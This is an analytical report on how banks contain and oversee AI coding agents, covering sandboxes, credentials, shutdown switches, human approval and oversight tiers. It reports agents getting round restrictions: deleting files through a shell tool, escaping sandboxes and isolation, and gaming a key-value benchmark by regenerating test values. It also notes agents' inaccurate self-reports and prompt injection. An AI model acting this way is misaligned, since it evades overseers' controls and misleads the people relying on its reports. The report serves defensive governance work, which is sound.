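Search usually ranks documents by how well they match the question, and an old page can match as well as its replacement. An outdated internal wiki contributed to an incident at Amazon in this way. A bank can reduce this problem by giving each document an owner and a review date, and leaving pages past their review date out of the search. Search also brings in text that the team did not write for the agent, which makes prompt injection possible, where the agent mistakes text it reads for an instruction.

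### Tools, and the agent built at Zup

An agent's tools determine what it can do, and the model relies on a written description of each tool's purpose and inputs. In *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup*, Pinto, Camargo and colleagues (2026) describe how Zup, a Brazilian technology company, learned to design the tools and descriptions for its agent, CodeGen. They all work at Zup, and they report their experience but no measurements. The paper doesn't say whether any bank uses CodeGen.

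CodeGen began in early 2024. Zup already had an AI assistant, StackSpot AI, which could answer questions and suggest code but couldn't edit files or run commands. Adding those abilities would have required substantial changes to a large product with other priorities, so two developers built a separate prototype. They first tried LangChain, a ready-made framework, but its early version assumed a straight sequence of steps and was poorly suited to the agent's loop. They wrote the loop themselves, which also made faults easier to trace. Newer frameworks now have a very similar design, and the team is moving to them.

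The finished agent has three parts. A command-line program runs on the developer's machine, a server handles logins and connections, and an orchestrator called Maestro runs the agent's loop. At the start of a session, the system collects some context for the model, such as the operating system, the project's structure and its recent changes. The tools act on the developer's files rather than on a copy, so the agent sees the project's current state, but a destructive command can do real damage.

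The team found that better tool descriptions, inputs and error messages improved the agent's reliability more consistently than better prompts did. A payment-search tool shows why this is plausible. If its description reads "find payments by date", the model has to guess which date, what format to use and what an empty result means. A general instruction to "be careful with dates" would not supply these details. A better description would state that the tool searches by payment date, takes dates as year, month and day, and returns at most 100 payments. If the model still gets the format wrong, a good error message states what to change.

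The team changed what some tools did. Models that rewrote a whole long file tended to drop parts of it or alter them slightly. CodeGen's edit tool therefore takes a file name, the old text and the new text, and replaces only the old text with the new. The model can still write a bad line, but it is much less likely to drop other parts of the file.

Another, weaker safeguard is CodeGen's instruction that the model read a file before editing it, because it might otherwise edit code that has changed or never existed. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the model follows the instruction. The edit tool could presumably enforce the rule by rejecting edits to any file the model hasn't read in that session.

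The team also learned that restricting one tool achieves little if another can do the same thing. When they blocked direct file deletion, the agent could still delete files through the shell tool, which runs commands on the developer's machine. The payments team would have the same problem if it stopped the edit tool from changing the ledger folder but let the agent run any command. A restriction should therefore cover every tool that could produce the effect it is meant to prevent.

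A team using CodeGen can disable the shell, block particular commands or require a person to approve each command. The system also logs every command it runs. Blocking particular commands is the easiest of these controls to bypass, since an agent might write a short, differently named script that does the same thing.

Developers can use CodeGen in two modes. In approval mode, they confirm every file edit and shell command, but the agent can read files freely. In autonomous mode, it works with little interruption. Developers usually began with approval mode and switched to autonomous mode as they grew more confident, though the company did not require this. The agent started work as soon as it received a request, so the team later added a planning mode for developers who wanted to check its approach to complex tasks first.

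Pinto and colleagues see approval mode as temporary support that developers stop using at their own pace. Letting developers choose when to switch is good for adoption, but their switching is weak evidence that autonomous use is safe. A developer may switch because the agent has earned her trust or because she is tired of confirming commands, and the paper gives no error rates that would distinguish the two. Pinto and colleagues also ask whether supervision should depend on the complexity of the task, the agent's record and how easily someone could reverse the action. For a bank, these criteria seem a better basis for supervision than each developer's confidence.

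Zup tests changes to the agent itself, including new tools, instructions and restrictions, before they reach all users. Banks have good reason to do the same, because one new line in a firm's standing instructions can affect every pull request its agents submit afterwards. Such a change deserves at least as much review as a change to the code.

### Whether configuration improves the code

Configuration takes time to write and maintain, and Zup's experience cannot show how much it helps. *A Few Pages of Markdown* offers some numbers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues sorted repositories into four levels according to the AI configuration that teams had committed to them:

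- Level 1 has no such files.
- Level 2 has rules, settings, coding standards or design documents that give the agent context.
- Level 3 adds skills, reusable commands or agents with defined roles.
- Level 4 has workflows that coordinate several agents.

The researchers developed the scale on 441 private repositories from 27 companies. Two-thirds were at Level 1, about a quarter at Level 2 and 9 per cent at Level 3, with none at Level 4. To check their classifier, they had people label files from 35 other repositories. The level based on the classifier's results matched the level based on the human labels for 34 of them.

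The researchers then applied the scale to open-source projects from an earlier study of coding agents. That study had compared how each project changed after adopting an agent with how similar projects changed without one. The main analysis covers projects that had not used AI programming tools before the agent. Of these, 214 had no configuration and 182 had some.

| Estimated effect of adopting an agent | No configuration | Some configuration |
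|---|---:|---:|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Density of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines of code added per month | +48% | +69% |

Code quality fell in both groups by two measures, static-analysis warnings and cognitive complexity, but it fell less in projects with configuration, even though they added more code. Cognitive complexity measures how hard code is to follow. It rises when, for example, programmers put conditions inside other conditions. Both measures are proxies for quality, and neither counts the faults that users encounter.

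A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the difference in complexity at about 1.3 times its standard error, below the usual threshold for statistical significance of about two. The two groups share comparison projects, so this calculation probably overstates the uncertainty somewhat, but the gap could still be partly or wholly chance. The evidence on warnings is weaker, because the gap is smaller and warnings in the projects without configuration already looked elevated before those projects adopted agents. When the analysis includes projects that had used other AI tools first, the gap in warnings almost disappears, at 23 per cent against 20.

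If the gap in quality is real, the configuration files may have caused it. A rule against unexplained numbers in code, for example, should directly reduce the warnings about them. The gap also widened in the months after adoption, as one would expect if the files were influencing the agents' work.

But configuration may also be a sign of a better-run team, since people who write down their coding standards may also review changes carefully and test them well. Projects with configuration were also more popular and more active, with a median of 389 pull requests, compared with 87 for projects without it. The study's design controls for differences between projects that stay constant over time, but not for careful teams responding better to a surge in agent-written code. The researchers also didn't know which models each project used, and the teams that wrote configuration may have had better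 ones.

The timing makes it harder to tell whether configuration improved results. The researchers measured configuration in November 2025, at the end of the study period. In the main analysis, only 3.8 per cent of the projects with configuration, or about seven, had committed any of it before the month they adopted the agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that this probably makes them understate the benefit, because some teams would have added rules after their code got worse. It could also make them overstate the benefit, because a team whose agent worked well from the start had more reason to keep using it and write files for it. Its good results would then be credited to configuration that came later.

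The researchers call their findings a source of hypotheses rather than proof of cause, which seems right. They still advise teams to commit a rules file and a coding-standards document before or soon after they start using agents. I'm cautious about the promised benefit, but the advice is reasonable because a few pages of text take little effort to write.

The study's numbers are harder to apply to a bank, which may keep its rules in a central platform or enforce them in the delivery pipeline. The study would put such a bank's repositories at Level 1 however well the bank ran them. But a bank with hundreds of repositories could test for itself whether instruction files affect faults. It could add the files to its repositories in a random order, before the agents start work, and compare the faults that follow.

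## What agents may access and how they are contained

If an agent's credentials give it access to a firm's ledger, a rule in its instruction file against using the ledger is the only safeguard. Firms therefore also restrict agents through the credentials they issue and the environment the agents run in. Suppliers have documented how their products do this, and government agencies have published advice. There is less evidence of what banks do, and it comes mainly from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

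### Whose login the agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is to run it under an engineer's login. The agent can then open whatever the engineer can, and its actions appear in other systems under the engineer's name only. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern because it is convenient. The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, with separate credentials and permissions and a recorded link to the person it works for.

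Suppose the engineer who assigns the date filter has permission to change ten of the bank's systems, but the filter requires a change only to the mobile app. If the agent uses her login, it can change all ten, so a misread request or a prompt injection could damage the payments service or the customer database. If the agent has its own identity, the bank can limit it to systems that the task needs and that the engineer has permission to change, which in this case means only the mobile app.

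Limiting an agent to what the engineer may do matters when the agent has more access than she does. Otherwise she could use it to do things the bank doesn't let her do, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber-security agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives a hypothetical case. A firm lets an agent write to files across its computers so that it can install security updates. An insider with no administrator rights asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

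A separate identity can also increase the risk. If the bank gave a single agent account, shared by every team, access to 200 systems, work on the date filter would expose all 200. The benefit comes from narrow permissions, which are much easier to set when the agent has its own account.

Borrowed logins also make the bank's records less reliable. If someone deletes a database table under the engineer's name, the log can't show whether it was she or her agent. NIST points out that this is a particular problem in finance, where a firm may need to prove who carried out a transaction.

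GitHub deliberately limits its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, to the repository where it is working, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in mid-2025 that some banks' "digital employees" had company logins. One BNY agent found weaknesses in the bank's systems, wrote code to repair them and asked a human manager for approval. BNY's agents did not have broad access to company-wide information. JPMorgan planned to decide case by case how much access to give its agents.

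An agent that looks for weaknesses may start work without a request from an engineer, so there may be no user whose permissions can limit the agent's. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, note that an agent may alternate between working on its own and acting for a user. The bank then needs to decide in advance what the agent may do on its own and name someone responsible for it.

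It is also hard to know in advance what access a task will need. The agent might discover halfway through the date filter that the server code it must change is in another repository. If the bank grants access to both repositories from the start, many tasks will have access they never use. If it grants access to only one, the agent has to stop and ask for the other. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list among their open questions how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. They propose software development as one of three possible test cases for a practical guide. NIST's project page still lists the project as soliciting comments, so banks are building these systems before the guide exists.

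If Goldman gave each of several hundred Devin instances its own identity, it would have to issue, check and cancel hundreds of identities as tasks began and ended. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that firms keep a register of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. An agent missing from the register should get no access.

### Sandboxes and network limits

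Permissions control which of the bank's systems will accept an agent's requests. A sandbox limits what the agent can do on the machine where it runs, and can stop it from deleting an engineer's files or reading passwords stored in another folder.

Anthropic's Claude Code runs on developers' own computers and originally asked for approval before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic figures reported by InfoQ (2026). Most of the requests may simply have been harmless, but people who click "allow" all day are also likely to read less carefully. Anthropic then used features of the operating system to let the agent write inside the project's folder and to block network access by default. Because safe commands inside these boundaries needed no approval, the number of requests fell by 84 per cent.

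That measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. But the sandbox removes one reason for engineers to switch the controls off, because it interrupts them less, and its limits hold even when they aren't paying attention.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict access to both files and the network. An agent under an attacker's influence could use open network access to send out any secret it can read. Restricting only the network is not enough, because the agent could change the files that keep it inside the sandbox and then reach the network.

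The network limit is usually an allowlist, a list of addresses the agent may contact. GitHub limits its coding agent's internet access by default to reduce the risk of leaking code or other sensitive information. Since April 2026, administrators can set these limits for a whole firm, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). They can also stop individual teams from adding addresses. However, by default the limits are set separately for each repository, so a bank that wants one rule for all its repositories has to change the default.

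Both controls slow some work. A programming task often needs a library, a package of ready-made code that the agent would normally download from the internet. The firm can keep approved libraries on an internal server and put that server on the allowlist, but someone has to maintain the server. The sandbox also cuts the agent off from systems it may need for a realistic test. If the transaction list draws on an old ledger, the bank must build a stand-in or accept that the agent's tests won't cover the ledger.

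### Short-lived credentials and read-only access

A sandboxed agent still needs some credentials, and these can leak. NIST warns that firms often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that a typical long-lived key works for anyone who has it. Someone who finds a key in an old log can probably still use it if it lasts a year, but not if it expired when the task ended.

Short-lived credentials require a service that issues and renews them all day. When the service fails, every agent that depends on it stops. A task that runs longer than its credential also fails partway through unless the harness can renew the credential. Short-lived credentials don't prevent damage during the task, because an agent with permission to delete a database can do so in a moment.

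The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise firms to confirm an agent's identity and authority at each request. A check made only at the start of a session can let an agent keep using access that the firm has since withdrawn. The agencies also advise firms to stop agents from changing their own permissions. When an agent starts other agents to do parts of a job, each helper should receive only the access its part requires.

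Read-only access limits a different failure, in which the agent changes or deletes something it only needed to read. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a sensible default for coding, in which the agent can read the repository but submit changes only to limited branches. Branches are separate lines of work that do not affect the main code until someone merges them. In the date-filter example, the agent could read the design documents and the database's structure but write only to its own branch.

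Some evidence for this approach comes from banks' security teams, though not from their programmers. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* reports a presentation by two practitioners, Gupta and Mittal. They said AI made analysts faster when it summarised, drafted and linked evidence, but created new incidents when teams asked it to make decisions or act on alerts. This is a conference account rather than a controlled comparison, and acting on a live alert is riskier than editing a code branch.

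A strict read-only rule would prevent a coding agent from doing its job, so the bank has to decide where to make exceptions. Even a read-only agent needs network limits, because an agent that can read customers' payments can disclose them if it has any way to send text out.

### Keeping agents out of production

When test systems are separate from production, a mistaken command destroys test data instead of customers' records. The separation has to cover credentials as well as machines, because an agent in a test environment can still reach production if its role has production access. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role for an outage that involved its coding agent.

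The delivery pipeline has credentials for production. An agent that can freely edit the files that define what the pipeline runs may be able to use those credentials indirectly. The bank should require separate approval for changes to these files, even when the agent is allowed to change the rest of the repository.

The main disadvantage is that a test system never quite matches the live one. The live system may contain a payment from 1994 with no booking date, while the invented payments in the test system all have one. A date filter may then pass every test but fail for the customer with that payment. A bank can reduce the problem by copying the odd features of its real data into the test data, without the customers' details, but it has to keep updating the test data as the live system changes.

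### Limits on time and volume

An agent that misunderstands a task may keep trying for hours. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical group of agents that repeatedly make new plans and pass unclear tasks to one another until they exhaust the system's resources. They recommend controls that interrupt long-running tasks. Such interruptions can also disrupt an attack.

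A time limit is simple to enforce but crude. If a bank's longest ordinary programming tasks take an agent four hours, a two-hour limit would cut off good work, perhaps with half the files changed, while a ten-hour limit could let a faulty agent run all night. An agent can also do a lot of damage in a few minutes, so the bank may want to limit volume too, such as the number of commands, changed files or open pull requests. Deutsche Bank's token quotas are meant to control spending, but they would also limit volume if they stopped an agent once its tokens were used up.

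Work in an agent's own branch is easy to interrupt because nobody depends on it yet. A job moving records between databases is much harder to stop safely, so a limit that could interrupt it needs a way to undo or resume the job.

### Records the agent cannot alter

If an agent can edit the log of its own actions, investigators can't rely on the log after something goes wrong. The agencies advise running agents without permission to write to logs, and holding any request to delete audit records until a person approves it. The systems an agent uses should also keep their own records. If the agent reports that all the tests passed, for instance, the bank can check this against the record from the program that ran them.

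These logs can be enormous, and the agencies warn that much of their content is repetitive and loosely structured, which makes important events hard to find. Storing everything is expensive, but a partial log may leave out the command that caused a fault. A full log may also contain customers' details or credentials that the agent read, so the bank has to protect it as carefully as the systems it describes. Booth and colleagues leave open how to make agents' records both verifiable and tamper-proof.

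### Shutdown switches

A shutdown switch stops an agent that its other limits have failed to contain. The bank has to cancel the agent's credentials, cut its connections, and find and stop every process it created. Closing the agent's window is not enough, because the agent may have started another agent or scheduled a command for later, and these can still run after the original agent stops.

Cutting off an agent's access is much easier when the agent has its own identity. If it uses an engineer's login, cancelling that login locks her out too, possibly while she is trying to repair damage the agent caused.

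A switch also stops useful work, and a false alarm can cause harm if customers depend on the agent. Stopping the agent writing the date filter would only delay a feature, and an engineer could take over the unfinished branch. But if a bank stopped an agent that checks payments for fraud, it would lose those checks unless it had a backup ready.

### What US banks changed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cyber-security tests escaped their intended isolation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No bank was affected, but several large and mid-sized US banks set up internal teams to check whether their systems had similar weaknesses. In November, a Reuters article carried by Hindustan Times reported that some US banks had since tightened controls on the agents they run internally.

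The article names none of these banks, and the number of sources varies a good deal from claim to claim:

| What unnamed sources told Reuters | Number of sources |
|---|---:|
| Banks are limiting what internal agents can access and improving how they detect and stop harmful activity | 4 |
| Banks are reviewing shutdown switches and studying how to detect an agent using an employee's credentials | 4 |
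| Banks have tested, reinforced or extended access controls that they already had | 3 |
| Banks are bringing agents into their existing systems for managing identity and access | 2 |
| Banks are restricting agents' credentials and isolating test environments from day-to-day systems | 2 |
| Banks are limiting how long agents can keep working | 1 |
| Banks are limiting how much work an agent can do | 1 |
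| Banks need to record what an agent accessed and did, and whether a person approved it | 1 |
| Banks are testing backup processes in case they have to shut down an agent | 1 |

The claims with one source may all come from the same person. A bank that is "reviewing" shutdown switches may not yet have one that works. The broad claim that banks are restricting access is fairly credible, because it has four sources and fits the agencies' published advice. The number of banks that have adopted any particular control is unknown.

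The report covers internal agents in general, including those in wealth management, payments and other corporate functions. It is unclear from the report how much of the tightening applies to coding agents. Restricted credentials and separate test environments would suit them well, but the backup processes described are for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Banks are testing these backups because shutting down an agent also stops its work. The work might return to staff or to older software, but only if the bank has kept enough of one or the other.

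Banks are putting much more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment, because agents can behave in ways that did not appear during testing, according to Naresh Raheja, a risk consultant and former official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. He is the only outside specialist Reuters names on internal agents.

OpenAI said the models in the July incident had fewer safeguards than its public products, so a bank using those products doesn't face exactly the same risk. But one of Reuters' sources concluded that written instructions alone may not prevent an agent from taking unwanted actions, and that lesson seems to apply more widely. Anthropic similarly says that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting round "restrictions nobody thought to write down". Restrictions in software can also have gaps, as Zup found with its shell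 tool. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, so a bank would be unwise to depend on any single control.

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than what banks appear to be doing. The date filter might qualify, but the advice seems to exclude the core banking code on which MUFG's technology subsidiary has tested agents. The guidance is not binding, and a bank could argue that even work on sensitive code is fairly low-risk until the merge if the agent is confined to a code branch and has no access to customer data or production. This argument is reasonable if the confinement works and someone reviews the code properly before the merge.

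### Deutsche Bank's ADA platform

A bank can apply these controls separately in each team or through a central platform. Deutsche Bank develops, monitors and controls its AI agents through a central platform called ADA. Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, the bank's technology chief, told Reuters in an interview published by CNA that ADA lets the bank oversee what agents do, manage risk and switch between AI models as the technology changes.

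A central platform makes agents easier to contain. It can keep one register of agents, give them all the same basic limits and let staff stop an agent without first finding the team that built it. If a model behaves badly, the bank could also switch to another, after testing it, and keep the agent's work going.

Deverdun did not say how ADA restricts agents, how many it manages, or whether it covers the coding assistants that the bank's developers use. ADA's controls would not apply to agents that teams run outside the platform. A fault in the platform could affect every agent on it at once, so ADA's own administrators and software need especially tight limits.

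Deverdun says Deutsche Bank is also preparing for its agents to deal directly with clients' agents, "with clear accountability and the right controls". The bank can limit its own agent's permissions in such an exchange, but it doesn't issue the other agent's credentials or keep its logs. NIST's project won't resolve this problem soon, because Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources from its first phase.

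## When a person must approve the agent's work

A well-confined agent can still write the wrong program, so a person at the bank has to approve its work at some stage. The bank can require approval of the plan before the agent writes code, of individual actions while it works, of the merge into the main code, and of the release to customers. Each approval catches mistakes that the others tend to miss.

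Banks have published little about which of these approvals they require. The evidence on how people respond to an agent's requests comes from interviews and surveys of software developers in general, and from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and so has a commercial interest in the findings. Kang proposes the most detailed scheme for regulated firms, but it has not yet been implemented.

### Four points of approval

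| Approval | What the person examines | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A short description of the intended change | A misread request, a poor approach, a change that is too broad | Coding errors and departures from the plan | Hard thinking at the start, and a wait before work begins |
| Single action | One command, file edit or request for access | Deletions, leaked secrets and other harm that leaves no trace in the code | Faulty logic | Dozens or hundreds of interruptions |
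| Merge | The changed lines and the test results | Faulty logic, weak tests, needless complexity | What the agent did along the way | Reading code that the reviewer didn't write |
| Release | Test evidence, earlier approvals and the rollback plan | Missing evidence, bad timing, faults that appear under live traffic | Anything the evidence leaves out | Delay, and staff to watch the release |

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct in the plan. If the agent's plan for the date filter wrongly mentions the booking date, an engineer can fix it by changing one word. Once the agent has written the code, the same correction can require changes to the screen, the server and the tests.

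Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the difference between what people want and what is in the written requirements the "requirement gap". In their example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name. The agent made it six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but its version no longer stored the values. The test values were predictable, so the new code regenerated them on request. Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users put in it. An engineer would probably have rejected this trick in a plan, but a plan may not include a trick that the agent finds halfway through its work.

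A person can stop harm that happens before the pull request exists only by approving individual actions. For example, an agent could send a file of passwords to an outside address, and its pull request would look the same as if it hadn't. However, approval requests often show too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), file edits usually come with a preview of the changed lines, but most requests show only a raw command on a single line.

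*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 (a few reports involved both problems), the approval request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows everything inside that program to run.

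If an engineer refuses a command that deletes a file, the agent may still look for another way to delete it, as Zup's agent could through its shell tool. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Let the Agent Do It?* that products should let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

Approving a merge is ordinary code review. It is well suited to catching faults in logic, such as a filter that drops payments made on the afternoon of 31 March. It is less effective when the request itself was wrong, because the reviewer may be working from the same request. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding more reviewers, human or automated, doesn't solve this if they all rely on the same incomplete requirements and the same tests.

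The release is the last chance to find out that the live system differs from the one the tests were designed for. Krentsel and colleagues recommend several stages, including shadow deployment before the canary release. In shadow deployment, the new version receives a copy of the live traffic, but customers see only the old version's answers. For the date filter, the bank could compare the two versions' transaction lists and find the customers whose old payments are missing. The person who approves the release then has evidence from real use. Because this takes time, Krentsel and colleagues want the effort to grow with the risk. They would let people delegate routine decisions while keeping authority over consequential ones. Their position paper doesn't test these recommendations.

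*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five per cent wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

Formal approval is only one part of overseeing an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most with long experience, about what they do before, during and after an agent's work. All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now. The researchers identified four forms of oversight.

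**Setting limits beforehand.** Developers wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete and chose how much it could do alone. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent whatever they did. One used an agent that another team had set up and didn't know who had chosen the model. That could easily happen at a bank with a central platform, where the person responsible for a change may have had no say in the agent's limits.

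Developers drafted a plan with the agent and questioned it, or split the task into pieces small enough to test separately. When they couldn't describe what they wanted, some wrote the most important lines of code themselves and let the agent fill in the rest. One had learned not to let the agent work alone on a whole project, because it would make a technical decision in one part and a different one hours later. The main difficulty was judging how much detail to give. An experienced colleague would know without being told that a payments feature has to be secure and fast, but the agent might not. Yet a developer who specifies every detail may spend more effort than the agent saves.

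**Watching live.** The developers rarely watched agents work. On production software they mostly gave agents small tasks, which one developer said took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is why so few people watched. If so, the habit of not watching is a poor fit for agents that now work for hours. The developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. The agent's account of its own reasoning was unreliable, and one developer estimated that it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time while sounding just as confident. Correcting an agent mid-run often failed, so some developers stopped it, rewrote the request and started again.

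Developers discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it, and one struggled to change even a font size. Each time a developer asked the agent to fix a fault, they had to read the whole change again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program as well.

To keep up, the developers used four shortcuts in these reviews:

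- They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

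If a developer must approve both the plan and the code but checks only the plan each time, the code goes unreviewed. Tests won't reveal that the agent misread the request if it wrote the same misreading into the tests. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing their work may catch a random slip, but both agents can misread a vague request in the same way.

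Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That seems a fair description of the job, but a bank that requires approval at the merge expects someone to read the code, and it will record the same approval whether the reviewer read every line or only the plan. The study can't establish how common each shortcut is, because it had only 17 interviews, mostly at one rich technology company.

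### How often people let agents act without asking

Frequent approval requests lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Usage data from 2026 suggest that this fatigue is widespread, at least when people approve single actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the requests for single actions, compared with about 93 per cent in earlier figures. Many had stopped the requests altogether:

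- A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them.
- Sixty-two per cent of users had used that mode at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.
- About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run unasked. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.

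People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, other research by Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Zup's developers moved to autonomous mode in a similar way. But Wu and colleagues point out that experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have replaced approving each action with a different kind of supervision.

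Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they saw but only 3 per cent of single actions. This comparison is more informative than the approval rate alone, because most requests are probably harmless. Plans may need correcting more often, and rejecting one early wastes little work. Still, the difference is some evidence that people exercise judgement when an agent gives them something substantial to review.

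Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. This pattern fits approval fatigue, although it may partly reflect that people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

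The testers were not risking their own code, so engineers working on a bank's systems might do better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went too far. Those who approved actions one at a time let through 40 per cent of the seven. They caught more than the testers did, perhaps partly because they had far fewer requests to review than someone in a long programming session.

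Some people in the same experiment wrote standing rules in advance. In the initial sample, they blocked overreach at a rate 25 percentage points lower than people who reviewed each action. They also approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their rules referred back to them. A bank therefore has some reason to set such rules centrally instead of leaving them to each developer.

Developers appear more careful in surveys, but many still admit to inattention. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 31 per cent said they were more careful at work than on personal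 projects. One interviewee said that clicking something every 10 seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

Even developers who carefully review an agent's code appear to approve some of its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and 61 per cent of them also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't, at 70 per cent against 43. That gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported and come from a sample that doesn't represent developers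 as a whole, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

An automated check can replace most of these requests. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, to block the risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to approve actions again. In the test with 1,053 people, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

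Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

In August 2026, auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans but remained optional for large firms and for customers who use Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, as MUFG's main bank does. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production. A bank could sensibly let software handle the many routine requests and ask a person about the few that could do serious damage, because an engineer is much more likely to read three requests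 a day than 300.

At present, individual developers often decide which work needs a person's approval. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1 per cent. Most of the variation came from neither source. A bank would presumably want the level of oversight to depend more on the work than on the developer.

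### Kang's three oversight tiers

Kang's scheme puts each programming task into an oversight tier, a class of changes that all receive the same degree of human approval. He argues that reviewing everything at the old pace would use up the time agents save, while reviewing nothing would leave a bank unable to show its supervisor that anyone was in charge. The three tiers run from strictest to loosest:

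- In tier 1, the agent stops before writing code. A person reviews the approach, changes it if necessary and approves it, and a person must later authorise the release.
- In tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release.
- In tier 3, the change goes live without human approval if it passes the automated checks. Software monitors it afterwards and calls a person if something looks wrong.

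Tier 1 requires a person to approve the plan and the release, tier 2 only the release, and tier 3 neither. The scheme doesn't set rules for approving individual actions. It adds to a firm's existing development controls, so a bank that already requires code review would keep that requirement.

Four ratings describe the risk of a task:

| Dimension | What it measures | Ratings, from highest risk to lowest |
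|---|---|---|
| Regulatory impact | Whether the code affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight | Strategic, non-strategic |
| Customer proximity | How directly the code affects customers | Direct, indirect, internal |
| Reversibility | Whether the bank can roll the code back without harming customers | Irreversible, partial, full |
| Data sensitivity | The most sensitive data involved in writing the code | Personal, business, public |

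The term "strategic" comes from the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk, where it covers the approval of credit, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals and transfers. A bank in another country would use its own regulator's list.

The scheme then applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

1. If the task affects a strategic function, it goes to tier 1.
2. If it affects customers directly, it goes to tier 2.
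3. If it affects customers indirectly and involves personal data, it goes to tier 2.
4. If it affects customers indirectly and is irreversible, it goes to tier 2.
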